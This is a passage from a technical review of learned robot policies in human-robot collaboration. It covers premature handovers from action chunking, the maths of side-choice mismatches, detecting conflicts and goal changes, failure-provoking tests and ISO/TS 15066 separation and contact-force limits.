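Zhao and colleagues introduced chunks partly to stop robots from freezing. A policy that predicts one step at a time may pause forever, because each image during a pause looks like the one before. A chunk can contain the rest of the pause and the movement after it. Xu and colleagues found that when the robot should wait for a person, this can make it move before the person is ready, a problem they call action leakage.

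Suppose that in one demonstration the robot holds a screwdriver for 50 steps (five seconds) and then hands it over. Training cuts the recording into overlapping 16-step chunks, one starting at every step. The chunk starting at step 30 contains only waiting, while the chunk starting at step 45 contains six steps of waiting and ten of handover. In the image at step 45, the partner may still be busy with the previous part, but the network learns that a handover can follow such an image. Since the image at step 30 looks much the same, the network will sometimes produce the handover there too.

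In this example, 15 of the 50 starting points have some handover movement in their chunk. Of these 15, 11 have handover movement within the first 12 steps, but only 3 have it within the first 4. With a short execution horizon, the robot therefore discards most of the leaked movement before carrying it out.

The few that remain may be mostly harmless, because the demonstrator steering the robot needed a moment to react. In the last two or three images before the robot moved, the partner's hand was probably already on its way, and a movement that follows such an image is not a false start. A simulation by Xu and colleagues illustrates this with a robot arm that must wait for a light before it picks up a block. In the 200 training episodes, the light came on after six seconds on average, and the arm moved 0.2 to 0.5 seconds later. An image with the light off was therefore never followed by movement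 within 0.2 seconds, but could be followed by movement later in the chunk. When the researchers left the light off for five minutes, the trained policy still reached for the block.

Premature handovers can still happen with a short horizon, because the network always commands some movement. These small movements add up until the arm reaches a position that appears in the demonstrations only during handovers, and the policy then completes the handover. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the premature handovers at the four-step horizon to this drift.

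More waiting data helps because it makes leaked chunks rarer. If the wait in the example lasted 30 seconds instead of five, only 5% of the chunks would contain any handover movement. But each demonstration would still contain 15 leaked chunks, and a robot with a 12-step horizon predicts 375 times in five minutes of waiting. Even a 1% chance of a false start per prediction would therefore cause almost four false starts on average.

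Xu and colleagues conclude that more waiting data can reduce false starts but does not solve the problem. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had more success with waiting data in *HABIT*. Their robot waits for a person to point at a container or a donut. In the first demonstrations, the person pointed immediately after the instruction, and the trained policy began to move before any gesture. The researchers then varied the wait, in equal shares, from zero to 20 or 30 seconds. The policy stopped moving prematurely and waited steadily for gestures that came up to four minutes late.

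The two results are compatible, since the early starts probably had different causes. In the pointing tasks, the policy could learn to treat the instruction as the signal to start, and random waits break that link. A pointing hand is also easier to recognise than a worker who is about to need a screwdriver. In the tasks that Song and colleagues class as collaborative, such as lifting dishes while a person lays a napkin under them, acting before the person was ready remained the most common coordination failure. Varied waits are easy to add and belong in any set of demonstrations, but no one has yet shown that they prevent early handovers.

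### Steering the robot back to its waiting positions

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose works while the robot is running and needs no retraining. A clustering program first finds the places where the arm tends to wait in the demonstrations, which they call basin points, and gives each a radius. While the arm is inside a basin, the network generates 16 candidate chunks instead of one and scores each of them:

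$$r = r_{\text{curr}} \cdot r_{\text{traj}} \cdot r_{\text{drift}}$$

The first factor is high when the arm is now near the basin point, the second when the chunk would end near it, and the third when the chunk would not carry the arm further away. As the network refines the candidates, the program repeatedly copies those with high scores and drops those with low ones. It aims for the distribution

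$$\pi_{\text{tilt}}(\mathbf{a}) \propto \pi_\theta(\mathbf{a})\, e^{\lambda r(\mathbf{a})}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the original policy. With the published setting of $\lambda = 2$, waiting gains at most a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, over leaving. The robot then carries out the candidate with the highest score, which favours waiting further.

This does not stop the slow drift, so a second mechanism pulls the chosen movement towards the basin point. The pull stays strong as long as at least one of the 16 candidates would end near that point. The arm can leave when all of them would end elsewhere, which should happen once the partner has clearly reached out. Both mechanisms switch off outside the basins, so neither corrects an arm that has drifted out.

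To test this, Xu and colleagues left the robot for five minutes at the point just before a handover, holding an object, while a person sat still with their hands on the table. They ran eight trials for each combination of horizon and remedy. The table shows the average number of complete premature handovers per trial, with the total distance the arm drifted in brackets.

| Remedy | 4 steps | 8 steps | 12 steps | 16 steps |
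|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 (1.04 m) | 0.0 (1.29 m) | 0.2 (2.20 m) | 2.8 (2.06 m) |
| Pull only | 0.0 (0.46 m) | 0.0 (0.40 m) | 0.0 (3.39 m) | 1.5 (3.19 m) |
| Biased sampling only | 0.4 (1.48 m) | 0.0 (1.21 m) | 0.2 (1.76 m) | 0.4 (1.84 m) |
| Both | 0.0 (0.49 m) | 0.0 (0.23 m) | 0.1 (0.24 m) | 0.0 (0.07 m) |

The combination clearly works at 16 steps, where the robot carries out everything it predicts. At shorter horizons, premature handovers were too rare to compare, since an average of 0.1 over eight trials means only one premature handover. Drift is better evidence at these horizons, and the combination reduced it at all of them.

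A 12-step horizon was not safe everywhere, although it looks almost safe in this table. At a handover in the radio task, the robot averaged seven premature handovers in five minutes with 12 steps and no remedy, and none with both mechanisms. Each condition had only two trials, but seven is far enough above the table's 0.2 to show that an engineer has to test each handover separately. A motionless partner is also an easy test, since Xu and colleagues saw more false starts when the person moved, as people do when assembling a radio.

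The remedy makes the robot slower to respond when the partner is ready. Over 50 handovers with a 12-step horizon, the average reaction time rose from 0.285 to 0.403 seconds. Only about 0.02 seconds of the increase is extra computing time, so most of it probably comes from the bias towards waiting. A stronger bias would delay the robot further, and Xu and colleagues warn that the wrong setting can keep the arm at its waiting position forever.

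### What happened with 16 people

The main study compared the two practical ways to avoid false starts, a four-step horizon without the remedy and a 12-step horizon with it. Sixteen people aged 19 to 55, most with little experience of robots, built the radio once with each version. Half of them used the four-step version first. All had practised with a robot that the experimenter steered.

Neither version handed anything over prematurely. The steered 12-step version finished significantly sooner and had fewer failures. It made more mistakes, such as grasps it had to repeat, but recovered from them quickly. The four-step version took longer to commit to helping. Most participants preferred the 12-step version because it was smoother and faster, and the five who preferred the four-step version found it more accurate.

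The robot also bumped people's hands more often with the longer horizon, averaging 0.5 bumps per person compared with 0.06 for the short one, or eight bumps in total compared with one. Each radio took ten handovers, so the 16 participants took part in about 160 handovers with each version. The robot therefore bumped a hand in about 5% of handovers with the long horizon and 0.6% with the short one. Counting repeated attempts would lower both percentages slightly. At these rates, someone who built 50 radios in a shift would be bumped about 25 times with the long horizon and three times with the short one.

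With only nine bumps, the size of the difference is uncertain. It was barely significant, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The two versions also differed in both the horizon and the remedy. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the horizon, because seven of the eight bumps happened outside the basins, where the pull is off. This rules out a direct effect of the pull in those seven cases, but not an indirect one, because a robot that sets off later meets a hand that has moved further.

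Most of the bumps happened when people held out a hand near the edge of the camera's view and higher than anyone had in the demonstrations. Recording demonstrations with more people and hand positions might prevent many bumps at either horizon.

Nobody complained about the bumps, but comfort is a poor measure of safety. People had little reason to complain, since at most eight of the 16 could have felt a bump from the long-horizon version, most of the contacts were light touches, and people tolerate some bumps from a robot that saves them time. Usability questionnaires did not distinguish between the versions either. A light touch from a plastic part is easy to ignore, but the same movement with the tip of a screwdriver, or towards a face instead of a hand, could cause an injury. "Light" was also the researchers' description, not a measured force. People who are used to being bumped may also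 stop watching the arm, which would make a harder contact more likely.

### Changing the horizon during the task

A single fixed horizon is a compromise, because smoothness matters most while the arm crosses free space and quick reactions matter most near the partner's hand. Several methods from 2026 choose a new horizon for each chunk. *PACE* (2026) applies a fixed rule to the predicted movement, so that a smooth transit and a contact can have different horizons. AutoHorizon, which Wang and colleagues developed from their study of attention in π0.5, estimates how far ahead the network's predictions remain reliable. In their demonstration, the horizon grew while the arm reached for a cube and shrank while the arm grasped it. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) mentions another approach, which measures how similar consecutive chunks are.

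These methods were designed for handling objects, and a partner changes which moments are critical. A handover begins with a long reach through free space, where the usual rules favour a long horizon, but the partner may move their hand during that reach.

The network's confidence is an unreliable guide too. Li and colleagues tested a method that ends a chunk early when the candidate actions disagree, and it never did better than the best fixed horizon. They point out that a policy can be confident just before an object moves away, and that a new image does not help when several actions are equally good. Comparing the candidates also delayed the next chunk.

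*Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) instead compares the predicted consequences of several candidate chunks, and the robot commits for as long as they agree. This would suit the table, because the robot would hold off committing while some predicted futures passed the pillar on the left and others on the right. However, the same model predicts all the futures, so they can all pass the pillar on the left while the partner is heading right.

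Adaptive horizons do not detect when the partner is ready, and Xu and colleagues argue that they therefore do not solve action leakage. The robot could end each chunk where waiting turns into movement and take a new image there. But a policy that starts every chunk with a short pause, like the later version on the conveyor, might then never hand anything over.

Another option is to separate the decision to start from the movement itself. *Premover* (2026) adds a small module to a vision-language-action model that detects when a spoken or written instruction contains enough information for the robot to begin. The module is meant to start the robot earlier, but an engineer could train a similar one to detect when a partner is ready to receive a tool. That module would be easier to test than the whole policy, because the engineer could count how often it starts the movement with no hand extended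 and measure how long it waits after a hand appears.

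## Finding mis-coordination when person and robot adapt to each other

In the earlier pillar example, a robot that chose at random between two equally likely joint plans mismatched an independent partner half the time. A cue about the partner's side makes mismatches less frequent, but how much less depends on how the robot uses it.

Suppose the partner's first step points to the correct side 90% of the time. After seeing it, the policy gives a 90% probability to both going that way. If the robot samples from this updated belief, it goes to the indicated side 90% of the time, and so does the partner. They mismatch whenever only one of them does:

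$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

A robot that always takes the likelier side mismatches the person only when the cue is wrong, which happens 10% of the time. A robot that samples would need a cue that is right about 95% of the time to do equally well. Diffusion policies sample by design, but an engineer can have the robot draw several sequences and take the side that most of them take. With five draws, the mismatch rate in this example falls to 10.7%.

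Real cues can be weaker. Before their stick study, Yang and Mavrogiannis tested the two parts of their inference on recordings from simulation. The part that uses the carriers' velocities identified the correct side 72.4% of the time. At that accuracy, a robot that samples a side from its prediction would mismatch its partner in 40% of cases, and one that always takes the more likely side would do so in 28%. The part that uses the object's position was right 98.9% of the time, but it favours neither side until the object has begun to swing round the obstacle, when there is less room to correct a mistake.

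### When both of them react

The calculation so far treats the partner's choice as fixed. In practice, both notice the mismatch and either may switch. If each switches sides with probability $p$, they resolve it in that round only when exactly one of them switches:

$$P(\text{resolved}) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

If two carriers each switch independently with probability $p$, their chance of resolving a mismatch in a given round is at most one half, when $p$ is one half. Two accommodating carriers who each switch 90% of the time resolve only 18% of mismatches per round, the same as two stubborn ones who each switch 10% of the time. The stubborn carriers usually both keep pulling their own way, and the accommodating ones usually both switch, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction.

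Even at the best value of $p$, one mismatch in eight remains after three rounds. If a round lasts 0.8 seconds and the table moves at 0.3 metres per second, the table gets 72 centimetres closer to the pillar in three rounds. The accommodating pair would still be mismatched at that point 55% of the time.

If the partner switches with probability $p_H$ and the robot with probability $p_R$, the chance of resolving the mismatch becomes

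$$p_H(1-p_R) + p_R(1-p_H)$$

This equals 1 when one always holds and the other always yields. Roles therefore matter even if they last for only one disagreement and the other carrier leads at the next obstacle. The formula also implies that a robot with only an estimate of $p_H$ should always yield to a partner who switches less than half the time, and always hold its course with one who switches more than half the time. With a partner who switches 30% of the time, a robot that yields resolves 70% of mismatches in one round, whereas a robot that switches at the partner's rate resolves 42%.

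To find such disagreements in a log, an engineer could use the measure of uncertainty from the stick study. The controller of Yang and Mavrogiannis computes the entropy of its belief about the side:

$$H = -\sum_{\psi} P(\psi)\log_2 P(\psi)$$

where $\psi$ is left or right. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 when both sides are equally likely and 0.47 when one has a probability of 90%. The controller that settled the side early did so by minimising this quantity, and it took wider paths than the other two.

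However, entropy near the pillar can be high either because neither carrier has chosen a side or because they have chosen opposite sides. The inference multiplies the evidence from the two carriers' velocities, so if the partner clearly moves left and the robot just as clearly moves right, the evidence cancels out. Computing one belief from the partner's velocity and another from the robot's would distinguish the two cases.

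Sudden movements would have been a poor sign of mis-coordination in that study. The human partners' average acceleration in successful trials did not differ significantly between the three controllers, although the controllers' success rates differed widely. The robot moved so slowly that people usually had time to change course gently.

### Estimating whether the partner will give way

Stefanos Nikolaidis and his co-workers developed robots that estimate how willing a partner is to change plans. In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) used recordings of joint work to group people into types with fixed preferences, and had the robot infer a new partner's type as they worked. The model in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov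 and colleagues, 2016) allowed for people who change their plan in response to the robot.

The model assumes that people remember only the last few steps and use them to judge what the robot is trying to do. A person who sees that the robot is following a different plan switches to it with probability $\alpha$, called adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the example of a person and a robot turning a table together, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

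The robot learns $\alpha$ by pursuing a plan that differs from its partner's and observing whether the partner switches. Suppose it starts with five equally likely values, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.5. If the partner clearly sees the robot's plan and keeps their own, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by $1-\alpha$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The average drops to 0.25, which is enough for the robot to conclude that it should yield. A second refusal lowers the average to 0.17.

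*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with 51 people who steered a robot arm by joystick to clear two bottles from a table. Participants chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then told the robot that the other one was better. The robot earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 for each step of clear disagreement. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the extra point for the better bottle offset about three steps of disagreement.

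By the last of three trials, nine of the 16 people who worked with the adapting robot guided it to the bottle they had not originally chosen. Only two of the 17 whose robot followed their preference changed goals at any point. People trusted the adapting robot more than one that always went to its own bottle, and the study found no significant difference in trust between the adapting robot and the obedient one. However, the researchers had warned people with the adapting or obedient robot that it "has a mind of its own". People with the unyielding robot got no such warning, which may partly explain their lower trust.

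The joystick task also differs from carrying because only the robot could move the arm. When two people or robots carrying a table push equally hard in opposite directions, the table doesn't move, so a robot whose goal is to finish has a reason to yield even without an added penalty. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), an overview of this work, reports that mutual adaptation also improved team performance in carrying, with similar trust ratings.

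In simulations of the bottle task, some people who never gave in still ended up at the robot's bottle because they began by moving straight ahead. By the time the robot inferred that they were stubborn, it was already close to its own goal and kept going. At the pillar, a robot that takes too long to find out whether its partner will yield may likewise get its way because it is too late to switch.

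Yang and Mavrogiannis object that a robot which guides people towards its own strategy needs to know better than they do, and it does not always. In the bottle task, the robot knew better only because the researchers had decided which strategy was better. A partner who has seen a child on the right of the pillar should not have to refuse twice before the robot gives way.

### Detecting a conflict through the load

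*Robots Taking Initiative in Collaborative Object Manipulation* (2023) notes that human pairs also start with incomplete plans and resolve conflicts as they go. When a person and a robot hold the same object, the robot can try to detect these conflicts from the forces on the object.

Al-Saadi, Hamad and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Conflicts During Human-Robot Co-Manipulation*, had people move a 2.5 kg box together with a robot arm. Force sensors at both ends let them split each partner's force into the part that moved the box and the part that the other partner cancelled. Suppose each partner pushes forward with 5 newtons, but the robot also pulls left with 20 newtons and the person pulls right with 20. The net force on the box is only 10 newtons forward, although each partner exerts about 21.

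An alarm triggered whenever the forces oppose each other would give false alarms. In the recordings, the robot's force often pointed against the movement even when the person and robot had the same destination, because each took time to react to the other. Al-Saadi and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 30 features of the forces and torques to distinguish between working in harmony, conflict over direction and conflict over where to stop.

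The study used 16 scenarios to produce examples of conflict. Each gave the robot and the person either the same target or different ones, and in some the person's target changed on the screen during the movement. Eight people did each scenario twice, without knowing the robot's target. The classifier was right in 88.82% of cases, but the same eight people supplied the training and test data, so it may be less accurate with a new partner.

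Even at this accuracy, the classifier can raise many false alarms. If conflicts made up 5% of the moments it judged and it was right 89% of the time in each category, seven out of ten alarms would be false. The system therefore removes brief errors by using the most frequent of the last 20 predictions, which span 0.16 seconds at the sensors' rate of 125 readings per second.

When the system detects a conflict, the robot gradually gives up its own target and follows the person through an admittance controller. Once the person's push has settled in a direction, the robot estimates a new target and helps again. In a second experiment with six people, this reduced the average force they applied by 42.65% compared with a robot that always followed, and by 30.6% compared with one that never gave up its target. The benefit came mainly from the trials with a conflict. When the person and robot had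 the same target throughout, people needed less force with the robot that never gave up its target, because it helped from the start.

In terms of the earlier formula, this robot always yields. Yielding resolves every detected conflict if the person holds, as people in the training experiments did because the researchers had told them to go to their own target whatever the robot did. A partner without that instruction may yield at the same moment, so that both follow and neither moves the table. A detector of opposing forces would miss this failure, because the log would show low forces along with the lack of progress.

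*A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* describes a more gradual method, in which the robot adjusts how much it helps based on an estimate of how much the person disagrees. If the robot wrongly detects disagreement, the person loses only some of its help.

People may not prefer the robot that detects conflicts best. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Resolving Conflicts in Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, a follow-up with 20 participants, Dincer, Al-Saadi and colleagues (2025) found that the learned detector gave better task performance than hand-written rules, an unyielding robot or a passive one. Participants still preferred the passive robot, which the researchers attribute to having more control and facing fewer demands.

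### When the partner changes goal

When a partner changes their mind, their earlier movements become misleading evidence. If the partner has been heading left for five seconds and then turns right, a robot that weighs all their past movements equally may keep predicting left until it is too late to respond. A robot that uses only the last movement reacts to the turn at once, but it also mistakes every stumble for a change of direction.

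Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, address mis-coordination in a kitchen, where a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 recipes. The robot has a collection of known ways to make each dish. It keeps several subsets of the person's past actions and checks whether any of them could belong to a single recipe. If none could, it infers that the person has switched recipes.

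The robot then decides which earlier actions still count. It discards the least general ones first, since washing or chopping is more likely to help with the new dish than a step found in only one recipe. For the subsets that fit a single recipe, it plans up to three actions ahead and favours actions that help with many of the recipes still possible. Because no action can be repeated, this leaves the more specific steps to the person, whose next choice then reveals more about what they are making.

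Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 combinations of a first and a second recipe, three times each. The simulated cooks either kept to one goal, changed it once without making mistakes, or changed it once with a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. Runs without mistakes averaged 28.7 steps. After a change of goal, the new method identified the goal sooner than three earlier methods and made its last wrong guess earlier. When the goal stayed the same, its last wrong guess was not clearly earlier than that of the main alternative, which updates the probability of each goal from the latest actions.

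The third kind of cook is the hardest test. A cook who takes about 14 of the 28.7 steps makes 1.4 mistakes on average but changes goal only once, so an unexpected action is more often a mistake than a change of goal. The method also did well on this test, adding few steps.

There is little evidence from real people. In the one physical demonstration, a researcher started making a berry smoothie, then switched to a parfait by adding yogurt to a glass instead of the blender. The robot recognised the change quickly, while the rival method recognised it only at the last step. The method also assumes that the person and robot take turns and that neither can wait, so it excludes the hesitation that causes trouble at the pillar. Computing each action took 2 to 5 seconds, during which a table moving at 0.3 metres per second would travel 0.6 to 1.5 metres. The method is therefore better suited to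 deciding which part to fetch next than which side of the pillar to take.

A robot can decide faster if it doesn't commit to one guess about what the person will do. Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, had people tie ribbons round four boxes while a robot stamped them. One version of the robot waited until it was 50% sure which box the person wanted, then chose a different box and stopped monitoring the person. A second version updated its probabilities and adjusted its movement throughout.

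The version that committed had a collision in eight of 26 trials, and the version that kept updating had none in 26. A collision meant that the robot's and the person's hands came within 8 centimetres of each other. The updating version took 64.6 seconds to finish its stamps, compared with 56.7 for the committing version, but the total time for the robot and the person to finish did not differ significantly. Participants rated trials with collisions lower but otherwise did not prefer either version.

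### Failures that hide behind good predictions

A prediction can come true because the robot acted on it. If the policy predicts that the partner will go left, the robot pulls the table left, and a partner who wanted to go right may follow. The log then records a correct prediction. In the bottle experiment, a robot that predicted people would choose its own preferred bottle would have been right about nine of the 16 people in the last trial, all of whom had originally chosen the other bottle.

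To check whether the robot is causing the behaviour it predicts, an engineer can score each prediction against what the partner did before the robot's movement could have affected them. Another test is to have the robot wait, or take the other side, in a small random share of trials with a light load. If the predictions become much less accurate in those trials, the robot had been causing much of the behaviour it predicted.

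Partners also learn the robot's habits. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* uses the term co-adaptation when at least two parties change their behaviour or mental models at the same time. This kind of learning can make a policy look better than it is, and it makes the team dependent on that policy.

Suppose the robot passes the pillar on the left nine times out of ten, and its regular partner has learned always to go left. They choose different sides 10% of the time. An update then makes the robot go left only half the time. This matches the recordings better, so a test against them would show an improvement, but the robot and the same partner now choose different sides 50% of the time.

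Experimenters already guard against habits that people carry over from one version of a robot to another. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave each of their 51 participants only one version. *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* instead had half the participants start with an adapting robot and half with one that never changed. Any improvement with the unchanging robot had to come from the person. An engineer can use the same design to compare an old policy with its update, with both experienced partners and newcomers. Before that, the engineer can, with little effort, run logged scenes through both versions and count how often the new one takes a different side.

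The fourth mechanism is false confidence. A model that knows only two options has to divide all its probability between them, even when the partner is doing something else. Suppose the partner stops to put the table down. The model might rate this movement as having a probability of 0.002 if the partner were going left and 0.0001 if they were going right. Starting from equal odds, it concludes

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{0.002}{0.002 + 0.0001} \approx 95\%$$

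The model is 95% sure of an explanation under which the movement was very unlikely. This can happen with the stick study's model, whose only options are left and right, and with the force classifier, which has to assign every movement to one of three patterns. The log should therefore include how well the best option explains the movement, as well as how it compares with the others. Ghose and colleagues do a version of this by checking whether any recipe fits, although a dish outside the collection would still look like a change to another known dish.

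### Provoking each failure on purpose

Waiting for these failures to happen by chance is slow, and the log does not record what the partner intended. The scenarios of Al-Saadi and colleagues are a better model because the experimenter knows both targets and when they diverge. The following tests adapt those scenarios to the pillar. They need a light, padded load, low speed and force limits, and partners who know that the robot may sometimes follow a different plan from theirs.

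1. Tell the partner privately which side to take and fix the robot's plan to the same side in half the trials and the opposite side in the rest. Record who yields, how long it takes and how far the table is from the pillar by then.
2. Repeat the mismatched trials with the robot free to switch. Ask some partners to hold their side, some to give way whenever the robot disagrees, and some to do what feels natural. Count the rounds in which both switch and those in which neither does.
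3. Change the partner's target through an earpiece at different distances from the pillar. In other trials, ask for a brief sidestep and a return to the original course. The robot should follow the first and ignore the second.
4. In randomly chosen trials, make the robot pause or take the side it considers less likely, then compare the accuracy of its predictions with that in ordinary trials.
5. Let partners practise until their results stop improving, then replace the policy with the update for half of them. Include newcomers who have used neither version.
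6. Ask the partner to do things that the recordings do not contain, such as putting the table down, changing grip or walking backwards. Check whether the robot's confidence falls and whether it slows down.

Trials where nothing goes wrong are just as necessary, because an alarm that sounds in every trial would pass all six tests. The table is a starting point for interpreting the results. Several causes can produce the same symptom, so an engineer should confirm the cause with the matching test before changing the policy.

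| Symptom in the log | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and partner set off towards opposite sides although the partner's first step was clear | The robot samples a plan instead of using the cue fully | Draw several plans and take the likelier side |
| The table swings from side to side, and both switch in the same round | Both yield at similar rates | Decide who yields in a disagreement, and have the other hold |
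| The table stalls under strong opposing forces | Both hold | Make the robot yield after a fixed short time |
| The table stalls with almost no force | Both wait for the other to lead | Have the robot slowly propose a side and give way to any push |
| Predictions are accurate, then wrong from one moment on | The partner has changed goal | Discard evidence that no longer fits, and keep updating during the movement |
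| Predictions come true, but the partner first pushed the other way | The robot's action produced the behaviour it predicted | Score predictions before the robot moves, and yield to early pushes |
| Mismatches rise after an update, mainly with experienced partners | Partners had learned the old policy's habits | Restore the old habits where possible, or announce the change and let partners practise |
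| Confidence is high, but no option explains the movement well | The partner's behaviour is outside the training data | Slow down and let the partner lead, then add such behaviour to the training, including through varied simulated partners |
| The robot begins to help while the partner is still busy | False start | Shorten the execution horizon or steer the arm back to its waiting position |

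## Limiting collision and contact force independently of the policy

Even a robot that detects mis-coordination well will sometimes miss it. When it does, the policy can't be the partner's only protection, because the robot's movement already depends on the wrong prediction. For example, if the robot wrongly predicts that the partner will step back, a software check that relies on that prediction will allow a push.

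Policies also don't reliably learn safe behaviour from demonstrations. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm sort blocks next to a person, take blocks from a person's hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. The learned policies completed 79% of the runs on average, but they broke the researchers' safety limits 56% of the time, and at least once in every run. In the sorting task, the robot broke the limit whenever it was moving while a person could have reached it before it stopped, even if the two never touched. The demonstrations had evidently not taught the policies to leave enough margin to stop in time.

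Testing alone is unlikely to show that a policy is safe enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than one handover in 10,000 causes an injury, an engineer would need about 30,000 handovers without an injury. That is 3,000 radios at ten handovers each, and the engineer would have to start again each time the policy was retrained. A separate limit on distance, speed or force works the same way whatever the policy outputs.

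Two such limits are common in industry. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it always halts before it reaches a person. Power and force limiting allows contact, but keeps the robot slow and light enough that the contact stays below set pain or injury limits. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covered both in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, ISO's main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates that specification. These standards supply the formulas for both limits, though they are not laws.

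### Keeping enough distance to stop

When someone walks towards a moving robot, the sensors take a moment to register it and the robot takes a moment to brake. The protective distance is the gap the robot needs at the start of this process in order to stop in time. For a robot that brakes steadily, it is

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s + C$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person, $T_r$ is the time before the brakes act and $T_s$ is the time the robot then needs to stop. The half appears because a steadily braking robot moves at half its initial speed on average. $C$ adds allowances for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can get before the sensors detect it.

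*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) uses 1.6 metres per second for the person's speed, a value from another standard, ISO 13855. Suppose the robot moves at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, and the allowances come to 0.2 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
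|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot while it brakes | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | | 1.09 m |

The person's approach makes up more than half of the total, so using a predicted speed instead of 1.6 metres per second can shorten the distance considerably. If the policy predicts that the partner will move at 0.5 metres per second, the first term shrinks to 0.20 metres and the total to 0.65, which lets the robot work much closer to the partner. But if the partner suddenly moves at 1.6 metres per second, the distance is 0.44 metres too short. The two would meet while the robot was still moving at 0.44 metres per second, or at 0.74 if measurement errors had used up the allowances.

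Slowing the robot is a safer way to reduce the required separation distance. A robot that moves at 0.3 metres per second and brakes just as hard stops in 0.09 seconds and needs only 0.55 metres of separation, even if the person approaches at full speed. The distance is shorter mostly because the person has less time to approach before the robot stops.

Speed and separation monitoring can't fully protect a person who is carrying a table with the robot, because the person's hands are already on the table. If the software treated the table as part of the robot, the robot could never move. Monitoring can still keep the arm and the base away from a partner at the far end of a long table, and it can stop the robot if a child runs up to it. Protecting the partner from the table itself requires a limit on contact force.

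### Limiting the speed of a contact

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the usual limit step by step. They model the robot and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them that represents soft tissue. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. By then, the two masses together have lost kinetic energy equal to

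$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2$$

where $v$ is the speed of the robot relative to the body part just before contact. The spring has stored this energy. Since a spring that pushes back with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$, the highest speed that keeps the force below a limit $F_{\max}$ is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load it carries.

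The force limits come largely from a University of Mainz study that measured when pressure began to hurt at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Earlier work by the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, described on DGUV's page *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, also contributed to the specification. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 standard kept the limits unchanged. The limits apply to slow, sustained pressure. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force.

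For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a sustained limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. A brief contact may reach twice that force, 280 newtons, which stores 1.57 joules. This agrees with the limit of 1.6 joules that Thumm and colleagues took from the final draft of the 2025 standard. For the hand, Thumm and colleagues give an energy limit of 0.49 joules and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. An energy limit $U$ can replace the force and stiffness in the formula, because $F_{\max}/\sqrt{k}$ equals $\sqrt{2U}$.

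The result also depends on whether the body part can move away. If the robot presses a hand against a wall, the hand can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating $m_H$ as infinite in such cases and using the stricter limits for sustained contact. Halving the force limit reduces the permitted energy to a quarter.

Suppose the arm's moving parts weigh 20 kg, so its effective mass is 10 kg when empty and 30 kg when carrying a 20 kg load. If the hand's energy limit, like the chest's, refers to brief contacts, the highest permitted speeds are as follows.

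| Contact | Empty arm | Arm with a 20 kg load |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 1.32 m/s | 1.29 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 0.63 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| Hand, clamped | 0.16 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Chest, clamped | 0.28 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

The load hardly matters when the arm hits a free hand, because the hand is light enough to bounce away. It matters much more for the chest, and most for a clamped body part, which has to absorb the robot's full kinetic energy. Clamping can happen at the pillar, where the table can trap the partner's hand.

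A robot on wheels makes this worse because, when it drives, the base adds to the effective mass. An 80 kg base raises the effective mass to 70 kg. The speed limit for a chest contact is then 0.35 metres per second if the partner can move back, but 0.11 if the partner is against the pillar. The top speed in the stick study, 0.3 metres per second, would be within the limit for a free contact but almost three times the limit for a clamped one. These figures are only estimates, and Hartmann and colleagues list applications with mobile platforms among those that Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes.

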